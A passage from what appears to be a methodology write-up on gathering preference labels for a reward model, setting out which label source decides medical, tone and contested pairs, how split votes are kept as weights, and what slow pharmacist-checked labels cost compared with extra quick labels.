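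| 450 other medical pairs with slow labels | The slow majority, if slow labels match the pharmacists more often than quick ones do on the 150 test pairs; otherwise a pharmacist decides wherever the two differ |
| 1,300 medical pairs with quick labels only | The quick majority, except in topics where fact sheets often reversed it; those pairs wait for slow labels |
| 1,000 tone pairs | The quick majority |
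| 100 contested pairs | The share on each side after the briefing, pooled within each topic |

Each contested topic has 200 answers from briefed raters, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If 60 percent of raters prefer the reserved answer, the developer can enter every pair on that topic twice, with a weight of 0.6 for the reserved answer and 0.4 for the other. Sheng and colleagues found that keeping split labels this way worked better than a majority vote when individual labels were unreliable. If the two teams' briefings lead to opposite majorities, the developer leaves the topic out of training.

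The slow labels on the 450 chosen pairs and the pharmacists' time on the fact sheets cost about 7,300 dollars. The same money would buy three quick labels each for roughly 3,000 more pairs. A developer who can afford both can train one reward model with the slow labels and another with the extra quick ones, then see which agrees more often with the pharmacists on the 150 test pairs. If the two models disagree on a fifth of those pairs, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about seven points, so the test would detect only a large advantage. Testing on 600 pairs would halve the margin but take another 75 hours of pharmacists' time.
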